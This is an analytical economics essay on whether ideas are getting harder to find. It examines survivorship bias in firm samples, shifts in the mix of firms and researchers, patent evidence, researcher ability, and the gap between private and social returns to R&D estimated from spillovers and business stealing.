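A firm that closes scores −2 and a new one scores +2. If each firm's weight is its average sales, a firm whose sales fall from $100 million to zero contributes −2 × $50 million, which equals the $100 million lost. In the 400-firm example, if all the firms start at the same size, the failures hold 18 per cent of total sales when they close. Their closure would lower the group's growth by about 2 percentage points a year, spread over the second decade.

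Treating a firm's disappearance as a loss is reasonable for a bankruptcy, but a firm that sells itself to a competitor may have had very successful research, and its sales continue under the buyer's name. A closed firm also has no researchers, so its growth per researcher is undefined. Economists have to add up sales and research for a group of firms and calculate the ratio for the group.

Modelling survival, as Olley and Pakes do, keeps the analysis at the level of the firm. It requires a believable account of why firms leave the sample, and one model may not fit both bankruptcies and takeovers.

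**Weighting by the chance of survival** gives more weight to surviving firms that were less likely to survive, so that they also represent similar firms that closed. Suppose a quarter of the 200 early failures had stayed open. Each of those 50 firms had a one in four chance of surviving, so each counts four times, and average growth is again 4 per cent in both decades. The method assumes that the 50 had the same prospects as the 150 similar firms that closed. It fails if every firm of some type disappears, and if only a handful survive, the estimate depends heavily on them.

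**Bounds** rely the least on any model. In the original example, the economist knows that all 400 firms averaged 4 per cent growth in the first decade and that the 200 survivors averaged 4 per cent in the second. If the missing firms would have grown by between −4 and 12 per cent, the true second-decade average lies between zero and 8 per cent, and research productivity could have fallen or risen. Assuming that the missing firms would have done no better than the survivors narrows the range to between zero and 4 per cent, which rules out a rise. When most firms are missing, as in the three-decade Compustat sample, such bounds will usually be too wide to be useful.

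Strict samples can also make other problems worse. Griliches and Mairesse argue in *Production Functions* that economists have resorted to "thinner and thinner slices of data" to deal with managers' choice of inputs. A regression that keeps only long-lived firms and compares each one with itself over time uses very little of the variation in the data.

### How far Bloom and colleagues' checks go

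Research productivity fell almost as fast with the 1 per cent floor as in the main sample, and Bloom and colleagues take this as reassurance that their sample rules aren't driving the decline. The check addresses the worry about firms that shrank for a decade and carried on, but not the worry about firms that vanished, because all 986 firms in it still have data for three decades.

The floor may even make the decline look steeper. Firms that did badly early on had more time to drop out of the sample, so the firms the floor brings back may include too many whose bad decade came late. As in the example, that would exaggerate the slowdown. Slower growth accounts for more of the decline with the floor than without it, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove that the floor caused a bias, because a genuine slowdown would have the same effect.

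Bloom and colleagues' census check addresses the concern that listed firms are unusual, but a firm still has to survive from one census to the next, ten years later, to enter the sample. They report about 2,700 observations for 1,300 firms, or roughly two for each. A private company that opened in 1993 and failed in 2001, for example, would never appear.

The better evidence that survivorship doesn't explain the whole decline comes from totals that include failed firms. Fort and colleagues' data on US firms show that R&D has roughly tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker has stayed fairly flat. This implies that growth per research dollar fell by about 3 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues estimate a fall of about 5 per cent a year for the whole economy. Neither number measures what happened inside a typical firm, because the number of firms and product lines also changed,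 but both are well below the 9 or 10 per cent that Bloom and colleagues find on average for listed firms. Survivorship is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but it could account for a good part of its speed, so the listed-firm rate is best read as describing companies that lasted.

Bloom and colleagues have published their data and code, so economists could test this more directly. They could take every firm that reported R&D in the 1980s, add up the group's sales and research in each later decade, count bankruptcies as losses and track acquired firms within the companies that bought them. They could then repeat this for firms that first listed in the 1990s and compare the two groups at the same age to see how much of the decline comes from ageing.

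## How changes in the mix of firms and researchers alter the trend

Even if economists could put every failed firm back into the data, average research productivity might fall without research getting harder anywhere. Suppose a sensor maker gets 0.08 percentage points of growth per researcher, a paint maker gets 0.02, and neither figure ever changes. Each firm starts with 50 researchers, so the average is 0.05. The paint maker then expands to 250 researchers, which raises its growth from 1 to 5 per cent a year. The average is now:

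(50 × 0.08 + 250 × 0.02) / 300 = 0.03

It has fallen by 40 per cent, although neither firm's research became less productive and one of them is growing five times as fast.

### Splitting an average into its parts

Let p be a firm's research productivity, s its share of all researchers, and P the average of p across firms, weighted by s. The change in P between two dates is the sum of four terms, in which "mean" stands for the midpoint of the two dates:

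within firms: sum of (mean s) × (change in p), over firms present at both dates

between firms: sum of (change in s) × (mean p − mean P), over the same firms

entry: sum of s × (p − mean P), over new firms

exit: minus the sum of s × (p − mean P), over firms that closed

Here is an example with all four:

| Firm | Researchers, earlier | Researchers, later | p, earlier | p, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
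| A | 40 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 20 | closed | 0.01 | – |
| D | not yet open | 80 | – | 0.01 |
| All firms | 100 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The within term is +0.006 because firm A improved. The between term is −0.009 because A's share of researchers halved. Entry contributes −0.014 and exit +0.007. In total, average research productivity fell by 0.010, or a fifth, even though no surviving firm became less productive.

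Fort and colleagues found a similar pattern among US firms with separate R&D laboratories. The number of these firms grew fivefold over four decades, while their average number of patents fell by almost half. Much of that fall came from newcomers that patented less, rather than from a decline in patenting at older laboratories.

Shifts between firms can't explain the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found in Compustat, because they measured the change inside each firm before averaging. Such shifts matter more for national totals and for any ratio that adds up the research of many firms. But a change in the mix of people and projects within a firm can lower that firm's measured research productivity.

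### Patents at all firms and at listed firms

Fort and colleagues tried to cover the whole mix of firms by matching Census records of all US private-sector employers outside farming to patents from 1977 to 2021. They estimated the link from research to patents separately from the link from patents to growth.

Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer price inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed firms in Compustat, the ratio followed the same path for a decade and then fell, ending below its initial level. Citations per dollar and breakthrough patents per dollar ended higher in both groups, but rose less among the listed firms.

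The firms that patent changed a great deal over this period:

| Share of US patents | Late 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, all patents | Over 70% | 30% |
| Manufacturers, breakthrough patents | 73% | 12% |
| Firms with over 10,000 employees | 58% | 48% |
| Firms reporting R&D in government surveys | 65% | 59% |
| Listed firms in Compustat | 63% | 55% |

Some of the manufacturers' decline comes from firms being reclassified into other industries. Fort and colleagues assign each firm to the industry where it pays most of its wages, so a company that closes its factories but keeps its designers may be counted as a wholesaler or a professional services firm. A study limited to manufacturing would then drop that company and its patents.

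Compustat's shrinking coverage explains only part of the gap between listed firms and all firms. A drop from 63 to 55 per cent of patents would, by itself, cut the rise in listed firms' patents per dollar from 1.5-fold to about 1.3-fold. The rest of the gap arises because R&D spending more than quadrupled at listed firms but rose 2.9-fold across all firms. Dividing 1.3 by 4/2.9 gives roughly 0.95, close to what Fort and colleagues found. Some of the extra spending may be research that companies had always done but not reported.

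The ratio for all firms also has a coverage problem, because it includes only firms that appear in the R&D surveys. The share of US firms reporting R&D in those surveys tripled between the 1970s and the 2010s. If the additional firms were small and obtained many patents per dollar, they would have pushed the ratio up.

The rise in the elasticity from 0.26 to 0.48 is better protected against this, because it comes from comparing each firm with itself. It means that doubling a firm's R&D stock went with 20 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 39 per cent more at the end. (In a much smaller sample of 128 firms, Hausman, Hall and Griliches had found the elasticity falling between 1968 and 1974.)

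Both elasticities are below 1, though, so a firm that expands its research gets fewer patents per dollar. If the whole 2.9-fold increase in R&D had taken place inside existing firms at an elasticity of 0.48, with nothing else changing, patents would have risen 1.67-fold and patents per dollar would have fallen by over 40 per cent. Patents per dollar instead rose by half, so new firms, a shift towards firms that patent more, or some improvement common to all firms must have more than offset the fall. Fort and colleagues don't divide the rise among these causes. The 1.5-fold figure is therefore weak evidence about a typical firm, and the rising elasticity is better evidence.

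Year effects, estimated for five-year periods, measure whether patenting has declined in all firms at once, after accounting for research. They show a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. One of these is the most familiar version, which relates patent grants to reported R&D.

The two declines and the other 16 results don't deserve much weight, because when the elasticity changes over time, the trend in the year effects depends on the unit in which R&D is measured. The year effect describes a firm whose R&D stock is one unit, which could be a thousand dollars or a million. With the elasticity rising by 0.22, switching from thousands to millions would raise the trend by 0.22 × ln(1,000), or 1.5 log points, which is a factor of more than four.

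### From patents to growth

Fort and colleagues relate growth in a firm's patent stock over five years to growth in its sales per worker, controlling for the firm's size and age. In 1977–1982, firms whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–2017, the same difference in patent growth went with sales per worker that grew 3.7 points faster.

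A second regression uses total sales, which brings in firms that opened or closed, and controls for employment. It splits the sales growth of patenting firms into three parts, shown here in percentage points per five-year period:

| Period | Sales growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
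| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) Patents account for 19 of the 70 points of growth over the four decades. The slowdown is in the last column, which was positive in every period from 1982 to 2007 and negative afterwards.

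One possible reason is a shift in market share between firms. An economy's productivity depends on how productive each firm is and on how much of the market the more productive firms hold. An essay in the magazine Asterisk on an earlier version of the study cites Census research by Ryan Decker and colleagues in which firms' own productivity kept growing at its old rate while less productive firms gained market share. An economist who saw only the slower growth in total productivity could mistake this shift for a failure of research.

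The patents column also poses a problem for Fort and colleagues. R&D spending nearly tripled, but the growth predicted from patents did not rise steadily. It should have risen roughly in line with spending if each dollar of research had kept adding the same percentage to firms' growth.

Several explanations concern measurement. The growth measure gives a firm's first patents the maximum score of +2, so its later patent growth has to be lower, however productive its research. Innovation is also erratic, and the data omit sales made by US firms' foreign operations. These points are fair, but a simpler explanation is that a growing number of new ideas can go with a constant growth rate.

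### What rising patents per dollar rule out

In the idea production function with λ at 1, dividing growth by researchers gives one measure of research productivity, and dividing the number of new ideas by researchers gives another:

growth per researcher = α · A^(−β)

new ideas per researcher = α · A^(1−β)

As A rises, growth per researcher falls whenever β is above zero, but new ideas per researcher fall only if β is above 1. If β is between zero and 1, new ideas per researcher rise while growth per researcher falls.

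Suppose β is 0.5 and an industry starts with 1,000 ideas:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of ideas | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Researchers | 100 | 200 |
| New ideas per year | 40 | 160 |
| New ideas per researcher | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Growth of the stock | 4% | 4% |
| Growth per researcher, in percentage points | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Each researcher finds twice as many ideas, but the industry still needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at 4 per cent. Rising patents per dollar are therefore evidence against a β above 1, but not against a β above zero. If λ is below 1, the evidence against a high β is stronger, because patents per dollar rose even though more research brings more duplication.

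Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents don't guarantee faster growth of the patent stock. They report that the national stock grew faster over the period, but its growth rate would have had to nearly triple, as R&D did, to keep growth per R&D dollar constant. Much of their dispute with Bloom and colleagues is therefore about whether to measure ideas by counting inventions, as Fort and colleagues do, or by percentage improvements, as Bloom and colleagues do.

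The limit of 1 also applies only if A is a count of ideas. Suppose that 1 per cent more ideas makes firms 0.25 per cent more productive, which is about the middle of the range that Fort and colleagues estimate for patents and sales per worker. If β is 0.8 when A counts ideas, it is 0.8/0.25, or 3.2, when A measures productivity. Patents per dollar could then rise even if the β for productivity was above 3, as Bloom and colleagues estimate it to be for the US economy. This conversion is rough because the 0.25 excludes the effect of one firm's patents on other firms. A larger economy-wide effect would bring the two values of β closer.

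Fort and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas never become patents, but reply that secrecy makes them undercount ideas, and that a steady link between patents and growth makes it less likely that important ideas have stopped appearing in patents. The first reply concerns the level of measured research productivity more than its trend. If firms have started to patent inventions they once kept secret, patents per dollar will rise with no increase in ideas.

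The choice of deflator is a smaller concern because it can't explain why Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues. Fort and colleagues consider consumer prices the cautious choice, because adjusting R&D for them counts rising skill as extra research. Dividing by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make the rise in patents per dollar 2.1-fold instead of 1.5-fold if skilled pay outpaced prices by 1 per cent a year for 35 years.

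### Less suited people entering research

The mix of researchers has changed as well. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, ask whether research has expanded by drawing in people with less talent for it. They estimate that the number of US researchers rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent.

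In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people first decide whether to go to college, and graduates then decide whether to do research. Average ability falls as research expands if the newcomers are less able than the people already there. Ekerdt and Wu can't observe ability, so they infer it from pay. Pay became more unequal among researchers and other graduates as both groups grew, which fits a widening range of ability. People about to leave research also earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are less able than average.

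From these patterns, they estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by 49 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu (2026), in a supplement to a newer version of the paper, put the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college, which raised graduates' share of the labour force from about 10 to 37 per cent by 2017. A smaller share of graduates chose research over other graduate jobs, which slightly offset the fall.

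Ekerdt and Wu conclude that research productivity, adjusted for researchers' ability, has declined half as much as economists had thought. Their 2024 growth calculations give a similar result. National data imply a β of 1.8 without the adjustment. The adjustment raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, and that growth is inversely proportional to β in their model, so β falls to about 0.97. The change in ability therefore accounts for about 46 per cent of the decline. With λ at 1, the feedback parameter r rises from 0.56 to just over 1.

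The adjustment makes much less difference to the estimates for listed firms. A 49 per cent fall over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year, while Bloom and colleagues' main three-decade figure for sales is a fall of 11.1 per cent a year. If listed firms' researchers changed in the same way as the national average, lower ability would explain only about a tenth of that fall.

Ekerdt and Wu show that dividing R&D spending by average wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't correct for falling researcher ability. Suppose a firm has 100 researchers, each with an ability of 1, and pays $100,000 per unit of ability, so its budget is $10 million. It then grows to 200 researchers with an average ability of 0.75, at the same pay per unit of ability. Its budget is now $15 million and its average pay is $75,000. Dividing the budget by average pay gives 200 effective researchers, but the firm has only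 150 units of ability. The correct divisor is the pay for a fixed amount of ability, which average pay doesn't measure.

This drag from falling average ability should disappear once research stops growing as a share of the workforce. As the population grows, additional researchers will still duplicate one another's work, which is the effect of λ, but their average ability need not fall if the population's range of talent stays the same.

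Other evidence suggests the same. Ekerdt and Wu report that in two long-running US surveys of young people, scientists and engineers in the cohort first surveyed in 1997 had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those in the 1979 cohort, while other workers' scores showed no such change. They also find that among inventors who received patents in the same year, those who entered in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who entered in the 1980s. They acknowledge that this gap may arise because newer inventors have less experience or need more time to master a larger body of knowledge.

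The main weakness of Ekerdt and Wu's estimate is the assumption that the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates came from a wider range of ability. Pay inequality can also grow because firms reward the same talent differently. According to their sensitivity figures, if the increase due to ability were 10 per cent smaller in both groups of graduates, the estimated fall in ability would be roughly 15 per cent smaller. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size. Immigration could also have offset some of the fall. When they let average ability differ between immigrants and other workers, the estimated fall since 1970 shrinks from 37.6 to 31.7 per cent, though this version gives immigrants an implausibly large advantage.

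### Research that defends a market position

A change in a firm's mix of projects can lower its measured research productivity even if its researchers are as capable as before. Suppose a chemicals company has 100 researchers developing new products, each adding 0.05 percentage points to its annual growth, and 20 who protect existing products by patenting variations that a competitor might use. The company grows by 5 per cent a year, or 0.042 points per researcher. If it expands the second group to 100, growth per researcher falls to 0.025 points, although each product developer still adds 0.05.

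Companies don't usually report how many researchers do defensive work, so the evidence is indirect. If rivals' research has sped up obsolescence as much as Ando and colleagues estimate, from 12.3 to 31.5 per cent a year, a firm whose R&D stock grows by 5 per cent a year would spend 86 per cent of its R&D budget on replacement, up from 71 per cent. It would need 2.1 times as much research to sustain that growth in a stock of the same size.

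The main estimate of θ also rose 1.9-fold, so each percentage point of growth in the stock now adds almost twice as much to productivity. This nearly offsets what could look like a halving of research productivity, leaving productivity growth per dollar of R&D about 10 per cent lower. The estimates of obsolescence are too imprecise to tell whether there was any net fall.

Defensive patenting could also inflate patents per dollar. A patent filed only to block a competitor gives other firms little to build on, so if defensive patenting alone explained the rise, citations from other firms per dollar should not have risen too. Fort and colleagues found that they rose for most of the period and levelled off in the final decade, so blocking patents probably don't explain the earlier rise.

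The stronger link between patents and sales per worker is harder to interpret. Sales per worker can rise because a patented invention improves a product or because the patent keeps competitors out and lets the firm charge more. Fort and colleagues suggest that large firms may have become better at excluding rivals from their ideas. Firms with more than 10,000 employees produced about 70 per cent of breakthrough patents in the 1970s, 59 per cent in the 1990s and about 70 per cent again in the 2010s. Their share recovered while growth from causes other than patents was weak. This timing fits the suggestion but does not establish it.

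According to Asterisk, the earlier version of the study found that the average patent's stock-market value had fallen, which the essay takes as a sign that markets reward invention less. Firms might instead be spreading each invention over more patents. The total value of patents per dollar of R&D would help distinguish these explanations. It should fall if markets reward invention less, and stay about the same if firms are only filing more patents per invention.

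## Business stealing and the gap between private and social returns

Suppose two valve makers share a market worth $200 million a year, and nothing they invent makes it any bigger. Each has sales of $100 million and an R&D stock of $20 million. Customers divide their spending according to the two stocks:

firm 1's share of the market = K₁^0.4 / (K₁^0.4 + K₂^0.4)

If firm 1 doubles its R&D stock, its sales rise to $114 million and firm 2's fall to $86 million, so all of firm 1's gain comes from firm 2. If both firms double their stocks, each sells $100 million again and the industry gains nothing. But an economist comparing the two firms when only firm 1 has doubled its stock would find that twice the research goes with 32 per cent more sales, an elasticity of 0.4. Firm 1's return would also look very high, because at the starting point an extra dollar of R&D stock brings in about a dollar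 of sales every year.

Knowledge spillovers cause the opposite error. Suppose a pump maker and a sensor maker share no customers but learn from each other's inventions. If either doubles its R&D stock, its own productivity rises by 3.5 per cent and the other's by 7.2 per cent (elasticities of 0.05 and 0.10). A regression that isolates the effect of a firm's own research estimates only the first elasticity, 0.05. But if both firms double their stocks, each becomes 11 per cent more productive, an elasticity of 0.15.

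The private return is what an extra dollar of R&D earns the firm that spends it, and the social return is what it adds to output across all firms. Business stealing raises the private return relative to the social return, and spillovers do the reverse. A firm's own accounts can't show which effect is larger, because both involve other firms.

### Who learns from whom, and who competes with whom

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated spillovers and business stealing together for publicly traded US firms. Their method works because the firms a company competes with are often not the ones it learns from.

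For technology, they sorted each firm's patents into 426 classes and calculated the share in each. The closeness of two firms is then:

closeness = sum of (share₁ × share₂) / √(sum of share₁² × sum of share₂²)

The sums run over all the classes. Closeness is 0 if the firms have no class in common and 1 if their shares are identical. Suppose the pump maker has 60 per cent of its patents in fluid mechanics and 40 per cent in electronics, while the sensor maker has all of its patents in electronics. Their closeness in technology is 0.4/√0.52, or 0.55. The same formula, applied to firms' sales shares across narrow industries, gives their closeness in product markets, which is 0 for these two firms.

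Each firm's technology pool is then the sum of all other firms' R&D stocks, each multiplied by how close the two firms are in technology. Its rival pool is the same sum using closeness in product markets. If the sensor maker has an R&D stock of $200 million, it adds $111 million to the pump maker's technology pool and nothing to its rival pool.

The *Supplement to "Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry"* (2013) reports how close pairs of firms were in technology and in product markets. The averages across all pairs were 0.038 for technology and 0.015 for product markets. IBM and Intel scored 0.76 in technology but only 0.01 in product markets, since Intel sold chips and IBM sold computers. IBM and Apple scored about 0.65 on both. Gillette and Valence Technology were close in product markets because both sold batteries, but they scored only 0.01 in technology because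 Gillette did its research on razors and other personal care products.

Both measures are proxies. The patent measure treats any two patent classes as unrelated, even memory chips and processors, and misses knowledge that spreads without patents. The sales measure misses whatever a company makes for its own use. Switching to data on subsidiaries, which include the chips IBM made for its own machines, raised IBM's product closeness to Intel from 0.01 to 0.07.

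### Predicted signs and estimates

Research by technological neighbours should raise a firm's market value, patents and productivity. Research by product rivals should lower its market value, because investors expect the firm to lose customers or cut its prices. But rivals' research should hardly affect the firm's patents and productivity, because it shouldn't change what the firm knows. Theory doesn't predict whether the firm will match its rivals' R&D or stop trying to compete.

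Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with data to 2015 and nearly three times as many firms. Each number below is the percentage change in the outcome when the pool is 1 per cent larger:

| Outcome | Technology pool, 2013 study | Technology pool, 2019 study | Rival pool, 2013 study | Rival pool, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
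| Market value relative to assets | 0.381 | 0.324 | −0.083 | −0.086 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.043 | −0.079 |
| Productivity | 0.191 | 0.236 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| R&D relative to sales | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

The 2013 results fit the predictions well. The only result in the later study that does not fit them is that rivals' research reduces a firm's patenting. Lucking and colleagues suggest that this is because patents cost money to obtain and become less worthwhile when competitors are doing more research.

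These results depend on giving each firm its own constant. When a 2010 draft of *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* compared firms without these constants, the estimated effects of both pools on market value had the wrong sign. Rivals' research seemed to make a firm more valuable, probably because promising markets lead to both heavy R&D and high share prices.

### Using tax changes

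Firm fixed effects don't account for events that affect many firms at once. If a discovery opens up a new field, every firm in it may do more research and become more productive, even if none learns from the others. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen therefore used changes in R&D that came from tax law.

The United States introduced a federal R&D tax credit in 1981, and its value to a firm depends on that firm's past spending. States later added their own. California's credit began at 8 per cent in 1987 and reached 15 per cent in 2000, while Michigan had none. The method has three steps:

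1. Use the locations of a firm's inventors to estimate how much research it does in each state, and calculate what R&D costs it after tax.
2. Predict each firm's R&D from that cost.
3. Build both pools again from the predicted R&D, and use them as instruments for the actual pools.

A state might raise its tax credit because local research is declining, which would undermine the method. The *Supplement* reports that neither a state's earlier R&D nor its income per person predicted its credit.

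In the 2019 study, using instruments leaves the effect of rivals on market value almost unchanged, at −0.085, and raises the effect of the technology pool on productivity from 0.236 to 0.287. But it lowers the pool's effect on market value from 0.324 to 0.102, probably because enthusiasm for a whole field raises both its share prices and its research budgets. This drop matters little for the estimated returns, which are calculated from the pool's effect on productivity.

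### From coefficients to returns

Let τ be the percentage rise in a firm's productivity when its technology pool grows by 1 per cent, and μ the percentage fall in its market value when its rival pool grows by 1 per cent. As before, θ is the elasticity of output to the firm's own R&D stock, K, and Y is its output. If all firms are the same size and equally close to one another:

private return = (Y/K) · (θ + μ/2)

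social return = (Y/K) · (θ + τ)

To see where these come from, suppose one of 100 such firms increases its R&D stock by 1 per cent. Its own output rises by θ per cent. The technology pool of each of the other 99 firms grows by 1/99 of a per cent, which makes each firm τ/99 per cent more productive. Together they gain τ per cent of one firm's output. Their losses from business stealing add up in the same way to μ per cent of one firm's market value. Multiplying by Y/K converts these percentages into dollars of output per dollar of R&D stock.

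The private return includes only half of μ because the innovating firm gains only part of the market value its rival loses. That part comes from output that shifts from the rival to the innovating firm. The rest comes from lower profit margins, which don't benefit the innovating firm. In a standard model where firms compete by choosing how much to produce, lost output accounts for at most half of the rival's loss, so using one-half gives the highest private return the model allows.

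Stolen sales are measured through the stock market because the regression for θ misses most of them. A firm that wins customers usually hires more workers and buys more equipment to serve them, and the regression holds those inputs constant. The formula for the private return therefore has to add the stolen sales back. The social return leaves them out because one firm's gain is another's loss.

For the 2013 study, θ was 0.043 and the median firm had $2.48 of sales for each dollar of R&D stock:

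private return = 2.48 × (0.043 + 0.083/2) = 21 per cent

social return = 2.48 × (0.043 + 0.191) = 58 per cent

A fuller calculation, which allowed firms to differ in size and in their neighbours, gave a private return of 20.7 per cent and a social return of 55.0 per cent. Estimated social returns were lower for small firms, which tend to work in technological niches where few others can learn from them.

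The estimated social return leaves out much of what customers gain. The 2010 draft acknowledges that it measures output as sales adjusted by a price index, so a benefit to buyers counts only if firms capture it in revenue or the index reflects it. The true social return is therefore probably higher.

In some industries, business stealing may be as large as the spillovers. For pharmaceuticals, the *Supplement* gives a μ of 1.6 and a τ of 0.98. Half of 1.6 is 0.8, so the social return is only slightly above the private return, and the standard errors (0.65 and 0.27) are large enough that the private return could be higher. Lucking and colleagues attribute the strong rivalry to "me-too" drugs, which compete with an existing treatment but add little to it.

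### How much the gap depends on the measure of closeness

The *Supplement* repeats the estimates with other ways of deciding which firms are close. The returns below come from putting each version's τ and μ into the simple formulas, with θ and Y/K kept at their main values:

| Measure of closeness | τ | μ | Private return | Social return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.191 | 0.083 | 21% | 58% |
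| Product markets from data on subsidiaries | 0.100 | 0.063 | 18% | 35% |
| Finer patent classes | 0.059 | 0.063 | 18% | 25% |
| Ignoring pairs that are close in both | 0.108 | 0.060 | 18% | 37% |

The private return barely changes, but the social return more than halves between the main version and the one with finer classes. Finer classes may be too narrow to capture real learning between related fields. Still, the main version gives the widest gap between the two returns of all four versions. The 2010 draft, which used a τ of 0.111, put the social return at only 38 per cent. Spillovers outweigh business stealing in every version, but the published claim that social returns are at least twice private returns is less secure.

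### Extending the estimates to 2015

An earlier version of the extended study, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, reported that the ratio of social to private returns had risen from about 3 to about 4. With θ at 0.015, τ at 0.231, μ at 0.086 and a median Y/K of 2.345, the formulas give:

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.086/2) = 13.6 per cent

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7 per cent

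The ratio of social to private returns is 4.2, up from 2.7 in the 2013 study, where the returns were 55.0 and 20.7 per cent. About two-thirds of the increase comes from the drop in θ from 0.043 to 0.015, and most of the rest comes from the rise in τ. With the old θ, the new ratio would be 3.2.

This apparent change over time comes mostly from a change in which firms were sampled. The new sample has 1,985 firms, compared with about 700 in the old one, and the additional firms are smaller. In the years that both samples cover, median sales were $153 million in the new one and $456 million in the old one. Ando and colleagues found a θ of about zero for small manufacturers, so adding small firms should lower the average.

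The new sample's own history confirms this. Lucking and colleagues let the coefficients differ between five-year periods, and θ was already only 0.008 in the late 1980s. The last three columns here combine their coefficients according to the two formulas:

| Period | θ | τ | μ | θ + μ/2 (private) | θ + τ (social) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 0.008 | 0.206 | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.214 | 4.4 |
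| 1990–1994 | 0.009 | 0.214 | 0.076 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 4.7 |
| 1995–1999 | 0.012 | 0.227 | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.239 | 5.6 |
| 2000–2004 | 0.021 | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.221 | 5.5 |
| 2005–2009 | 0.018 | 0.197 | 0.075 | 0.056 | 0.215 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2015 | 0.017 | 0.196 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.213 | 3.3 |

If anything, the ratio of social to private returns fell between the first period and the last. Using national figures for Y/K, Lucking and colleagues put the social return at 64 per cent in 1985 and 61 per cent in 2015, and the private return at 15 per cent and 18 per cent. They describe both returns as broadly stable, which seems right given how small the changes are.

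The level of the private return is harder to believe. The 13.6 per cent is a gross return, and it is less than the 15 per cent of its R&D stock that economists usually assume a firm loses to obsolescence each year. Taken literally, these figures imply that the median firm loses money on its last dollar of research. Either the estimate of θ is too low, perhaps because errors in the R&D data bias it towards zero, or firms gain from research in ways that the formula misses. Obsolescence reduces the social return less. When a competitor's design makes a product unsaleable, the firm that developed it loses its investment, but other engineers can still use what the firm learned.

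### Reading a trend in private returns

The table shows that the returns to firms can be a misleading measure of how easily they find ideas. In these data, θ + τ was 0.214 in the first period and 0.213 in the last, so by this measure a given percentage increase in everyone's research added about as much to output as before. Over the same time, θ roughly doubled from 0.008 to 0.017, much like the rise from 0.010 to 0.019 that Ando and colleagues found in census records. The rise in θ alone would suggest that research became twice as effective.

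A private return can rise because research produces better ideas, because firms take more sales from each other, or because they keep more of their knowledge to themselves. Only better ideas raise the social return. The period estimates are too noisy to distinguish between these explanations. The rise in θ is about twice its standard error, while the changes in τ and μ are each at most about one standard error.

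Different measures of the private return can also move in opposite directions. The effect of a firm's own R&D on its market value fell by 37 per cent between the late 1980s and 2010–2015, while the effect on its productivity grew. Faster obsolescence, which Ando and colleagues attribute to rivals, could explain both changes. A dollar of research might now raise productivity by more but for fewer years, so investors would pay less for it.

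Even a constant *social* return doesn't mean that research productivity is constant. In a simple growth model, Lucking and colleagues show that the social return equals economic growth from ideas divided by R&D's share of output. If ideas add 1.5 per cent a year to output and R&D takes 3 per cent of it, the social return is 50 per cent. If the workforce then doubles while growth and R&D's share of output stay the same, the social return is still 50 per cent, but there are twice as many researchers, so growth per researcher has halved.

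This is how a stable social return can coexist with the steep declines in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Lucking and colleagues say this combination is to be expected if β is about 1. But that value follows from their assumption that the stock of ideas is the sum of all past research, so it isn't an independent estimate.

### Growth that replaces a rival's product

A firm that takes a rival's customers has usually made some real improvement. Suppose a sensor brings in $50 million a year, and a competitor captures the whole market with one that is 5 per cent better. The competitor's sales rise by $50 million, but buyers gain only about $2.5 million. If the original maker had made the same improvement, buyers would have gained as much, but the maker's sales might have risen by only $2.5 million. A study that measures ideas by sales growth would count the competitor's improvement as 20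 times as large.

The original maker's loss should cancel most of the competitor's gain in an average across firms. But when Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied listed firms, they kept only decades in which a firm grew. This rule would keep the competitor's gain and could easily drop the original maker's loss.

Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, used employment records for private businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate how much US growth comes from firms replacing other firms' products. A firm that takes over a rival's product should suddenly gain many jobs while the rival loses many, whereas a firm that improves its own product should change size only slightly. They found fewer very large gains and losses than there would be if replacement were the main source of growth, and concluded that existing firms' improvements to their own products matter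 more.

This is reassuring about growth in the whole economy, but less so about firm-level sales. If replacement provides a quarter of all improvements, and each adds 20 times as much to a firm's sales as an improvement to its own product, replacement still accounts for about 87 per cent of the sales gains. The inference from jobs is also indirect, because a firm that loses a product may move the workers who made it to another.

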